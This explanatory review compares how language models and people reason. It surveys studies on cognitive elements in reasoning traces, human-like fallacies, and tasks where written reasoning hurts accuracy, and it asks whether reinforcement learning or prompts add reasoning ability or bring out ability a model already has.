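A model's answer can depend on its written steps even if no person would have taken those steps, so whether a prompt induces reasoning that resembles human reasoning is a separate question. Resemblance can mean several things. A model and a person solving the rolls problem might use the same operations, such as splitting the problem in two. They might use them in the same order and with the same control, such as checking the result because it looked odd. Or they might make the same errors, such as counting the 20 teachers. Each of these similarities can occur without the others. Researchers have mostly looked for them in texts and answers, because a recording of someone thinking aloud contains nothing comparable to the activity inside a network.

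### Twenty-eight elements

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) listed 28 "cognitive elements" from psychology and philosophy, then searched for them in reasoning traces, which are records of the steps that models write or people speak.

| Group | What it covers | Elements |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants | Properties that valid reasoning keeps throughout | Logical coherence, compositionality, productivity, conceptual processing |
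| Metacognitive controls | Choosing, monitoring and adjusting one's approach | Self-awareness, context awareness, strategy selection, goal management, evaluation |
| Representations | Ways of organising knowledge and steps | Sequential, hierarchical, network, ordinal, causal, temporal and spatial organization |
| Operations | Actions that build, check or change representations | Context alignment, knowledge alignment, verification, selective attention, adaptive detail management, decomposition and integration, representational restructuring, pattern recognition, abstraction, forward chaining, backward chaining, backtracking |

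Their running example is a child building a Lego spaceship. The child breaks the ship into body, wings and cockpit (decomposition), tests whether two bricks hold (verification) and asks whether the ship is turning out as intended (evaluation). Forward chaining means reasoning from known facts towards the goal. Selective attention means picking out the relevant details, which Kramer and Baumann call filtering. Most of Kramer and Baumann's eight operations have a counterpart on the list.

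Li and colleagues' collection contains 192,212 traces from 18 models, but their comparison with people uses far fewer. About 170,000 of the traces come from 16 text models working on 10,597 problems. Another 18,000 are curated solutions to image problems, whose source Li and colleagues count as one model, although some were written from templates and refined by other models. For the human comparison, they wrote 30 problems and recruited 240 people online to solve some of them while thinking aloud, which produced 1,346 usable traces. Fifteen of the text models attempted each of the 30 problems once, producing another 450.

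Of the 30 problems, ten were story problems with a definite answer, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten were case analyses. Case analyses are "ill-structured", meaning that their goals are unclear and several solutions are defensible.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the passages in each trace that showed each element, and scored the element 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). Li and colleagues had developed the model's instructions on a pilot set of human traces, using two human annotators' scores as the reference.

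Every element that people used also appeared in the model traces. After an adjustment for length, the models scored higher on 25 of the 28 elements. They scored 67% higher on sequential organization, the arrangement of steps in order. People scored higher only on context awareness (by 22%), self-awareness (by 7.5%) and spatial organization, which hardly appeared in either group.

An earlier abstract of *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* reported, based on only 54 human traces, that people showed more abstraction and conceptual processing than models. The current version reports the opposite, with abstraction averaging 0.49 in people and 0.79 in models, and conceptual processing averaging 0.58 in people and 0.99 in models. The finding was therefore not stable, perhaps because the human sample was small or because the method changed.

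### What a spoken trace leaves out

People thinking aloud don't mention steps they have practised so often that they no longer notice them. Someone who divides 42 by 6 will say "seven" without mentioning the division. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the human traces therefore understate what people did, which could partly explain why most elements scored higher in models.

Length may explain some of it too. The median trace had 475 words for models and 326 for people, and longer traces contain more elements. To correct for this, Li and colleagues multiplied each score by

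$$\frac{\ln 368}{\ln w}$$

where $w$ is the number of words in the trace and 368 is the overall median. The correction is mild. It raises the scores of a 326-word trace by about 2% and lowers those of a 475-word trace by about 4%, so some effect of length probably remains.

The human lead in self-awareness is also smaller than it seems, because it came from failed attempts, in which people sometimes remarked that they were not good at this type of problem. GPT-4.1 judged 507 of the 1,346 human answers (38%) correct, while the averages in the paper imply about 80% for the models. Among correct traces, self-awareness was slightly higher in models (0.87) than in people (0.82). Context awareness was still higher in people in correct traces, at 0.55 against 0.49 for models.

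In one diagnosis problem, a close friend takes a day or two to answer texts, although the friend is attentive in person and active on social media. A human participant explained that slow replies hurt because "timely texting is important to me". Olmo 3 7B, a small open model, wrote about "the situation the user described". Both diagnosed a mismatch in communication styles. Their traces may differ more because the participant has personal experience of friendship than because the two used different methods of reasoning.

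### Control when the problem gets vague

The comparison is more revealing when the kind of problem changes. These are the changes in average score, on the scale from 0 to 2, between story problems and case analyses:

| Element | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (checking a step) | −0.16 | −0.76 |
| Evaluation (judging overall progress) | −0.08 | −0.72 |
| Goal management | +0.08 | −0.38 |
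| Self-awareness | +0.12 | −0.16 |
| Sequential organization | −0.49 | −0.41 |

People kept monitoring their reasoning when the problem had no definite answer, whereas the models wrote much less about checking and goals. Li and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because reinforcement learning rewards models on problems with checkable answers. People reduced their checking far less than the models did, though it makes some sense to verify less when there is no calculation to redo. The last row also contradicts the earlier abstract's claim that models narrow to rigid sequential processing on ill-structured problems, since both models and people used less sequential processing on them.

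People and models also fail differently. When people answered wrongly, their logical coherence score fell from 1.81 to 1.02, while the models' score fell only from 1.94 to 1.77. A listener can often tell that a person's reasoning has gone wrong, but a model's wrong solution reads much like a right one. Models' wrong traces contained far less verification than their correct ones (0.21 against 0.79), so a lack of checking is a better warning sign than a contradiction.

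A model can write about checking its work without being good at it. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 operations separately instead of looking for them in traces. They took the operations from the cognitive architecture ACT-R and related theories. To test metacognition, they had models answer a question, state their confidence, judge their own reasoning and revise the answer if they wished. The models showed notable weaknesses in metacognition.

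To examine the order of reasoning elements, Li and colleagues graphed which elements in each trace follow, contain or coincide with others. The models most often began with forward chaining, which opened 36% of their traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on diagnosis problems. But the sequence most strongly associated with success began with selective attention, so the models tended to start solving before they had established what mattered in the problem. Studies from the early 1980s found a similar difference between expert physicists, who first represent a problem by its underlying principles, and novices, who work from its surface features.

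The contrast doesn't hold everywhere. On story problems, the successful sequences of both people and models began with forward chaining, so starting straight away is fine if the problem is simple enough. On case analyses, selective attention came second in the typical human sequence and third in the typical model sequence, which is a very small difference. Some of the elements are also odd as steps. Both case-analysis sequences begin with logical coherence, but coherence is a property of a whole argument, so it can't be completed before the rest of the reasoning.

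### Prescribing the order that worked

Li and colleagues then gave models the successful order as an instruction, which they call test-time reasoning guidance. To find that order, they measured how strongly each element $e$, and each connection between elements, went with a correct answer $c$:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(e,c)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{P(e,c)}{P(e)\,P(c)}}{-\ln P(e,c)}$$

This is normalised pointwise mutual information. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they only ever occur together. Suppose half of all traces are correct, 40% contain selective attention and 30% meet both conditions. If correctness and selective attention were unrelated, only 20% would meet both, so the measure is $\ln 1.5 / 1.204 \approx 0.34$.

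For each problem type, the sequence starts with the element most associated with success among those that open correct traces. It then repeatedly follows the highest-value connection to a new element until it has seven elements. A program writes the sequence as a list with arrows, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 turns the list into a prompt.

The prompt for dilemmas has three phases. The model first isolates the values, people and constraints in conflict. It then builds up alternatives and chooses a way to decide between them. Finally, it examines the decisive details while keeping the whole consistent. The prompt's sequence came from successful model traces, so it doesn't make a model follow the order people use. However, the successful sequences of people and models shared five of their seven elements.

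Li and colleagues tested 15 open models on 11 types of problem. For each model and problem type, they chose 50 problems, half that the model had originally solved and half that it had failed. They ranked the models by ordinary accuracy and split them into three groups. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Group | Models | All types | Well-structured | Ill-structured | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
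| Strongest | Qwen3 8B, 14B and 32B; OpenThinker 32B; R1-Distill-Llama 70B | +5.3 | +5.9 | +9.7 | +18.8 |
| Middle | R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, 14B and 32B; s1.1 32B; Olmo 3 32B | +1.0 | +4.7 | +2.7 | +8.0 |
| Weakest | R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B; DeepScaleR 1.5B; R1-Distill-Llama 8B; Olmo 3 7B; DeepHermes 3 8B | −3.6 | −2.7 | +0.8 | +3.2 |

The strongest group's accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.3% over all types. Even these models were well behind the best of their time, and DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate model in the collection, was not included. The weak models lost accuracy, and the two smallest lost the most, 13.1 and 9.5 points. Li and colleagues think this happened because following a plan in several phases while solving a problem is itself demanding.

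The gain on ill-structured problems depends heavily on dilemmas. The strongest group gained 8.4 points on case analyses and 2.0 points on design problems, which is within the margin of error.

A gain of 18.8 points on dilemmas also couldn't occur in ordinary use. These five models averaged 89% on the full set of dilemmas without guidance, so they could gain at most 11 points on average. The larger gain was possible only because the researchers had filled much of the sample with failures.

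Selecting failures is a further problem. A strong model that failed a dilemma once will often solve it on a second attempt without help, and a weak model that solved one will often fail it the second time. If only the guided answers were second attempts, strong models would appear to gain and weak ones to lose even if the guidance did nothing, which is roughly the pattern in the table. The baseline of 59.0% suggests that Li and colleagues at least graded the unguided answers again, since the selection alone would have put it closer to 50%, but their description doesn't say clearly whether these were new attempts. Chance recovery can't explain all the results, because DeepHermes ordinarily solved only 28% of case analyses but gained 26 points on them (and lost 20 on algorithmic problems).

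Dilemmas have no answer key, so GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had also written the guidance. Guided answers may have scored better partly because they covered the kinds of consideration that Claude tends to cover. The dilemma prompt was also the longest, at 1,215 words. Li and colleagues compared it only with no guidance, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of long, thorough instructions. Giving models the same seven elements in a shuffled order would be a simple test of whether the order matters.

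### Seven moves without a list

Researchers who search reasoning traces for 28 elements from psychology will probably find them. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) instead derived their categories from the traces. They collected 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks and examined the first three words of every sentence. They kept openings that contained only common words and occurred in at least 100 traces and three benchmarks. A program then grouped the remaining 5,464 openings, such as "let me check", by similarity of meaning, which produced seven groups. The last column of the table shows which of the 28 elements roughly match each group.

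| Move | Typical openings | Nearest of the 28 elements |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating | "let me think", "let me verify" | Strategy selection, verification |
| Grounding | "the question is", "looking at" | Selective attention |
| Constraining | "we need to", "so we need" | Goal management |
| Inferring | "so the answer", "thus final answer" | Forward chaining |
| Hypothesizing | "alternatively perhaps", "for example if" | None close |
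| Qualifying | "hmm", "but the problem" | Evaluation |
| Backtracking | "wait", "wait no" | Backtracking |

The seven moves appeared in every model and every benchmark. They don't include decomposition, abstraction or pattern recognition, although cognitive prompting relies on all three. The models may still have used them, because the method uses only the first three words of each sentence, and a sentence that begins "we need to" can introduce a smaller problem, a principle or an equation. The list of 28 elements also has none for considering a supposition, even though Evans and Stanovich count hypothetical thinking among the defining features of Type 2 processing.

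The clustering also involved more judgment than the word "unsupervised" suggests. Lee and colleagues tried six to eleven groups and chose seven because that number gave the best agreement with a language model that sorted the passages independently. Three such models put 70% to 76% of passages in the right group, compared with 14% expected by chance, so the groups are recognisable but not sharply separated.

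Backtracking is on both lists, but the word can describe different behavior. A person who says "wait, no" while working on a hard problem may be about to abandon the whole approach, while a model that writes it is usually rechecking one step. In *ReasonOps*, Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 examine 1,294 instances of model backtracking on graduate-level science questions. Of these, 85.4% only rechecked a single calculation or claim, and 1.6% abandoned the strategy.

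The link between reflection and wrong answers depended on the problem's difficulty. Lee and colleagues compared "reflective" moves (qualifying, hypothesizing and backtracking) with the other four, which carry the argument forward. On problems that most models solved, forward moves outnumbered reflective ones by 44 percentage points in correct traces but by only 7.5 in wrong ones. On problems that most models failed, this gap did not differ significantly between correct and wrong traces. These are correlations, and a model that has already gone wrong will naturally use more reflective moves.

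The models also had distinct habits. A classifier could use the moves and characteristic phrases in a trace to identify which of the 12 models wrote it, with 80% accuracy. Any comparison between models and people averages over these differences, and presumably over similar ones among people.

### Traps that models outgrew

Errors can reveal a reasoning process that a tidy explanation hides. For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) wrote 150 new problems modelled on the bat-and-ball puzzle and two similar puzzles, and gave them to people and a series of OpenAI models. In one problem, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The tempting answer for the camera's price is 40 cents, but the correct answer is 20 cents.

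| | Correct | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| People | 38% | 55% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest and earliest models rarely gave the tempting answer to these puzzles, because they hardly understood the question and replied with things like "a lot". As models grew, they began giving the tempting answer more often than people do. This human-like error lasted for a few model generations, then abruptly disappeared.

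Written steps explain only part of the change. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3 to use algebra, it always wrote steps, and the tempting wrong answers typical of people fell from 80% to 29%. But correct answers rose only to 28%, because other, less human mistakes replaced most of the tempting ones. When the researchers stopped GPT-4 from writing steps, it still got 88% right.

Solved examples worked better than the instruction to use algebra. After seeing 30 of them, the GPT-3 model got about 78% of the potato-and-camera problems right without being asked to reason. All of these problems can be solved by subtracting the stated difference from the total and halving the result. The model had presumably learned this shortcut, which would have let it avoid the trap without the reflection that a correct answer is usually taken to show.

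### Fallacies that a theory predicts

Some human-like errors have proved more persistent. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked for the errors that the erotetic theory attributes to discarding a possible answer too soon. NeuReasoner's question lenses are based on the same theory.

Suppose that either Mary has an ace and some other player has a king, or John has a queen and some other player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally could hold a king while John has a queen and someone else has a jack. But in one study, 60% of people agreed that it does follow. The king seems to confirm the first possibility, so they drop the second.

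A program based on the theory generated 383 problems on which it predicts a fallacy, and Richardson and colleagues gave them to 38 models released up to early 2025. They set the problems in invented worlds, such as an alchemist's laboratory where "cosmic dust is transmuting", so that the models couldn't have seen them before. For each model they calculated

$$\text{fallacy rate}=\frac{\text{wrong answers that the theory predicts}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

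A larger share of mistakes were the predicted ones in models that rank higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The rank correlation was 0.36, which is statistically significant but modest, and many of the 38 models are closely related, so they aren't 38 independent cases. The share of correct answers averaged 41% and had no relation to the ranking, so the higher-ranked models didn't reason more logically on these problems.

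The order of the premises also affected the models' conclusions, as it does people's, although it makes no logical difference. When the researchers reversed the order, most models committed significantly fewer of the predicted fallacies. GPT-4.5 answered correctly in 68% of the cases where it had previously committed one, and Google's Gemma 3 27B did so in 20%.

No people took part in this experiment, so it compares the models with a theory of human error. Other studies support the theory, but nobody knows how often people would commit the fallacy on these 383 problems.

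### When thinking does harm

Deliberation makes people worse at some tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six such tasks from psychology and tested whether writing out steps also makes models worse at them. They expected harm on three of the tasks, where putting things into words seems to cause the problem, and less on the other three, where the problem depends on limits or abilities particular to people.

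One of the first three is artificial grammar learning. Participants see strings of letters that obey hidden rules about which letters can follow which. They can then recognise new valid strings without being able to explain how, and in some studies they do worse when told to put the rules into words. Liu and colleagues gave models 15 valid strings and asked whether another string obeyed the same rules. Guessing would score 50%.

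| Model | Direct answer | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

On a smaller sample, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7%, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% answering directly. The paper highlights this 36-point gap, but the 23-point drop within GPT-4o is the better measure because it involves only one model.

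The second task was recognising a face among others that fit the same description. People do worse after describing the face, and all six models that could process images did worse with written steps. In the third task, participants learned labels that mostly followed a simple rule but had exceptions. People who look for explanations are drawn towards the rule and learn the exceptions more slowly. Written steps also slowed every model, and one needed more than four times as many rounds.

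The other three tasks gave mixed results. People who try to explain how two statements could both be true become worse at noticing that they contradict each other, but step-by-step reasoning usually improved models' performance, perhaps because their training data includes a lot of formal logic. People are better at judging how far a glass can tilt before it spills when they imagine the movement than when they reason about it. Models can't imagine the movement, and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. People can also choose badly when they deliberate over options with too many features to remember, but a model has the whole list in its input, and step-by-step reasoning helped.

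Liu and colleagues largely predicted this division, so the parallel is more convincing than three matches out of six would suggest. It is useful for predicting where reasoning steps will do harm, but it explains little about why they do. Describing a face in words may lose its details for both people and models, but the two might fail at the grammar task for unrelated reasons.

Several later studies found that reasoning can hurt models' performance, but they did not compare the models with people. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets that required inferring a pattern from examples, and direct answers consistently did better than written reasoning. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped models understand what people mean in social situations, but on trick questions about wording or everyday physics it sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer. *To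 Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that on questions about what other people believe, longer reasoning was associated with failure. Harder questions could cause both, but limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, so the length itself seems to have caused some of the failures.

### Inherited from human writing

All of these similarities might arise because models learn from text that people wrote, which is full of worked solutions, second thoughts and fallacies. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica (2023) make this argument about errors in *Humans in Humans Out*. On 61 problems from the erotetic theory, they found that human-like fallacies rose from 18% of answers with GPT-3 to 34% with GPT-4, and they suggest that the more advanced models had absorbed more of the thought patterns in their training data. The same argument applies to the 28 elements, because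 a model that imitates written reasoning well will write passages that look like decomposition or verification, whatever computation produces them.

In partial reply, Li and colleagues report that twelve elements were significantly more prominent in the correct traces of both people and models, led by forward chaining, compositionality, selective attention and decomposition. Because people and models are such different reasoners, this overlap may reflect what the problems require of any solver.

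Two things weaken the evidence for this. GPT-4.1 both marked the elements and judged the answers, so a clearly written trace could have scored well on both. The agreement between people and models also depends on the measure. Across the 28 elements, the differences between correct and incorrect traces correlated at 0.62 between people and models when Li and colleagues used the presence scores, but at only 0.29 when they used each element's share of the trace.

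Where a method came from doesn't determine whether using it counts as reasoning. Most people learned long division from a teacher or a book, and they are still dividing when they use it. That a model learned its methods from people is an objection only if it copied the wording without the procedure.

Experiments that change the problem can help tell these apart, because a model can't copy its response to a new manipulation. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025) gave people and models the same new word-analogy task. Interference from words with similar meanings hurt the performance of both, and it led people to work through the analogy in sequence. The effect of reversing premises in the alchemist's laboratory is evidence of the same kind. But similar sensitivities can have different causes, and order may affect a model because it processes text from left to right. Richardson and colleagues therefore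 decline to infer that people and models share a process.

Li and colleagues propose testing the elements one at a time, for example by changing the outcome of a verification step and seeing whether the answer changes. If a check suggests that 8 + 6 × 7 isn't 50, a person will go back and look for the mistake. A model that keeps its answer after a failed check has only reproduced the wording of verification.

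## Whether prompts add an ability or reveal one

A prompt that raises a model's score may supply an ability the model lacked or bring out one it already had. Researchers who write structured prompts usually assume the ability was already there, as the title of *Eliciting Reasoning in Language Models with Cognitive Tools* suggests. Researchers have tested the same question much more thoroughly for the training that produces reasoning models.

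### The argument from unchanged weights

The argument for elicitation has two premises. First, a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the network computes. Second, some prompts bring an ordinary model close to one trained to reason, as cognitive tools seemed to do for GPT-4.1 and NeuReasoner for Qwen3. On this argument, the ability must already have been in the weights, and training only gets the model to use it without such prompts.

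The first premise is true, but a prompt can carry a method as well as a request. The success of the least-to-most prompt on SCAN shows that the model could follow a procedure written by a human, but it doesn't show that the model could have found one itself. The argument works better for "Let's think step by step", which contains no method for any particular problem.

The second premise has a different problem, because both "ordinary" models had already been trained in ways that could have taught them to reason. NeuReasoner ran on the same weights as Qwen3's thinking mode, so it could use anything the model had learned from reasoning training. A cleaner comparison is between a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the same model after reinforcement learning.

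The answer also depends on what "already there" means. A model might solve a problem on its first try, or only once in a hundred tries, which is of little use to someone who needs one answer. It might also never solve the problem alone but succeed when somebody supplies a plan or a hint, in which case part of the ability lies outside the model. Most of the dispute about training concerns problems that a base model rarely solves.

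### Rewarding only the answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model can learn to check and backtrack without a prompt that mentions either. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained a model called R1-Zero directly from a base model. The prompt only told the model to reason first and then answer. For each question the model wrote 16 solutions, and a program rewarded correct answers and the required format, ignoring the content of the steps. If $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, its "advantage" is

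$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, ignoring the format reward.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its solutions grew longer, and more of them contained checks, reconsidered steps and alternative approaches. One intermediate version interrupted its algebra with "Wait, wait" and went back over the steps. R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, in several stages, starting with thousands of more readable examples.

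DeepSeek calls these behaviours self-developed, but its account of the base model fits better with reinforcement learning drawing out abilities the model already had. The base model's training text included a lot of mathematics and code, along with many reasoning traces, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

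### Habits a model needs beforehand

The same training doesn't work equally well on every base model. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two 3-billion-parameter models to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen 2.5 solved about 60% of the problems and Llama 3.2 about 30%.

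Before reinforcement learning, Qwen checked results, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviours that appear in successful attempts, so Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Llama showed these too rarely to improve much. They first fine-tuned it on solutions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet displayed these behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Fine-tuning on solutions with wrong answers worked just as well as fine-tuning on correct ones, but solutions of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama's score at 30% to 35%.

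Further training on mathematical web pages had a similar effect if the researchers selected pages that showed the four behaviours, but not if the pages lacked them. This is good evidence that a model's habits affect what it can gain from reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence about which habits matter, because every set of examples that showed any of the behaviours included backtracking. When the examples contained all four, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking but reduced subgoals and working backwards. Setting subgoals is decomposition, the operation with the best record among prompts, so at least in this game, training didn't reward every habit that is useful to prompt for.

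Llama's improvement doesn't clearly support either side of the argument. Its weights had to change before it used the behaviours often enough, and Gandhi and colleagues did not test whether a prompt could have had the same effect.

### Counting success over many tries

To find out whether a base model can solve a problem at all, researchers let it try many times. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent tries succeeds is

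$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k tries, averaged over a set of problems. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of tries and problem B in 2%, and after training it solves A in 90% and never solves B. Its average accuracy on one try rises from 11% to 45%. But in 256 tries the base model will almost certainly solve both problems (99.4% for B), while the trained model can solve only A. Training therefore lowers pass@256 from nearly 100% to 50%.

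*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this pattern. The table shows the percentage of 821 held-out maths problems that Qwen 2.5 7B solved as training went on.

| Training steps | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

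Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's accuracy on the first try but reduced the total number of problems it could solve. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones.

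The claim that training narrows the range of problems a model can solve is less secure than the claim that training fails to widen it. At 256 tries, models trained with three of the six algorithms compared solved about as many problems as the base model, or slightly more. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. In the example above, a group of 16 tries at problem B would contain no correct solution 72% of the time, so training would seldom reinforce one. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems preserved the rare solutions, which suggests that the narrowing is an avoidable side effect.

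### Lucky answers

With hundreds of tries, a model may guess the right answer by chance. Yue and colleagues therefore removed AIME problems that looked guessable and read the base model's solutions to the hardest remaining ones. For five of the six problems they could judge, at least one solution had sound reasoning.

One solution printed as correct is less convincing. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The base model got a negative number, wrote that this was impossible, and started over twice before reaching the right answer, 73. It used 1,924 for the sum of the items instead of 2,024, and 805 instead of 905, but the two errors cancelled out. The solution does show the base model checking its work and backtracking, even though its reasoning contained mistakes.

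Wen, Liu and colleagues make this objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They count a try as successful only if both the steps and the answer are correct. On this measure, a trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. An automatic verifier judged the steps, so the result depends on how well it recognised incorrect ones. Luck also can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results, because they saw the same pattern in programming, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible.

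A more recent experiment supports them on easy problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) picked out 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved 23.5% of them on one random try and all 29 within 64 tries. A short period of training mostly improved formatting, and longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

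The same test would work for structured prompts. If a model given only the question and up to 64 tries solved every problem it solves with Kramer and Baumann's eight operations, the operations would have made good solutions more likely without making new ones possible.

### A better way to sample

Taking the best of many tries requires an answer key. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) looked for a way to get one good answer from a base model without a key, training or a special prompt. Their method favours complete solutions to which the model assigns a high probability. It samples each solution $x$ in proportion to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of the whole solution and $\alpha=4$.

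Suppose a model can write one solution that begins with algebra, with probability 0.4, and two that begin with trial and error, with probability 0.3 each. If each solution's probability is raised to the fourth power, the algebraic solution gets 61% of the total, since $0.4^4=0.0256$ and $0.3^4=0.0081$. Lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model less random, applies the power to one token at a time instead. At the first token, trial and error has a combined probability of 0.6, and $0.6^4=0.1296$, so the model would begin that way 84% of the time, even though the most likely complete solution begins with algebra.

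Nobody can list every possible solution, so the method approximates this distribution. It repeatedly picks a random point in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how likely it is compared with the old one. These are the percentages solved by Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Karan and Du's method | Reinforcement learning on maths |
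|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, sampling alone came within four points of reinforcement learning. But 19 of the 25 points it gained came from lowering the temperature, which takes no extra computation, while the full method generated almost nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. Sampling also beat reinforcement learning in programming, but the reinforcement-learning model was a weak baseline because it had trained only on maths. With another model, Phi-3.5-mini, that training lowered the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

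Even so, the results are strong evidence that prompts elicit an existing ability on problems of this difficulty. The correct solutions were already among the base model's likely outputs, and it produced them without a prompt that named an operation.

### What training can extend

Solutions that a base model never produces are harder to teach through reinforcement learning. If all 16 tries at a problem fail, every reward equals the mean of zero, so no solution gets an advantage and the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to solve this by training models on a few solutions from a teacher before each round of reinforcement learning. They chose about 20 problems per round at the edge of what the model could solve in 256 tries. They instructed the teacher to use several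 approaches and include explicit self-reflection, so a structured prompt helped produce the training material.

Average accuracy at 256 tries rose by 9.8 points across five models and three sets of maths problems, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 problems that the base models had never solved, 226 became solvable, although the totals imply that 38 problems the base models had solved were no longer solved.

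Some of this gain may have little to do with reasoning. The untrained Qwen3 8B solved only 23.3% of AIME 2024 in 256 tries, but Javadov and colleagues measured 74% on AIME for the thinking mode of a Qwen3 model of that size. Something in the test, perhaps a length limit or an unsuitable prompt, seems to have lowered the model's score, and training could have taught it to cope with that. The improvement also needed a teacher, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning finds new methods by itself. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions could solve problems that its base model couldn't.

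In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which methods a model had seen. They gave a small Qwen model arithmetic problems with scrambled symbols, which kept it from relying on familiar sums. In some problems, the model had to find the result given a starting value and a series of operations, which suits working forwards. In others, it had to find the starting value given the result, which suits working backwards.

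One version of the model learned from forward solutions, another from backward solutions and a third from a random mixture. All three scored about 80% on problems with two to five steps. After reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine steps, the forward model levelled off at about 60% and the backward model at about 50%, but the mixed model reached at least 95%. It improved mainly by learning which method to use for which problem. Getting better at each method helped less, and no new method appeared. Self-Discover tries to achieve the same matching by prompting the model to select from a list of ways to reason, and it too needs someone to supply the alternatives first.

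A model can also go beyond its earlier abilities by combining skills it already has, but the results depend on the training exercises. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on single skills often scored 69% or more on them, but did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. Accuracy also stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the answer to one was needed for the next. A model with 4 billion parameters then scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, which it had not been trained on, compared with 40.3% after training without the pairs.

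*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) makes the clearest claim that reinforcement learning can teach a model a new strategy. It used artificial programming-style puzzles designed to need methods unlike those the model knew. After training in stages, the model fully passed every problem in one family. Artificial puzzles make it easier to rule out earlier exposure, but they don't show how often ordinary training teaches new strategies.

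Base models have also changed since 2025. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model whose training included a reasoning stage. The paper tests the model on hard problems without worked examples, because examples can limit how long it reasons, and reports that other recent base models also solve such problems, though sometimes rarely. An ability found in a base model like this one may therefore have come from the reasoning stage rather than from ordinary text.

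### A capacity without a trigger

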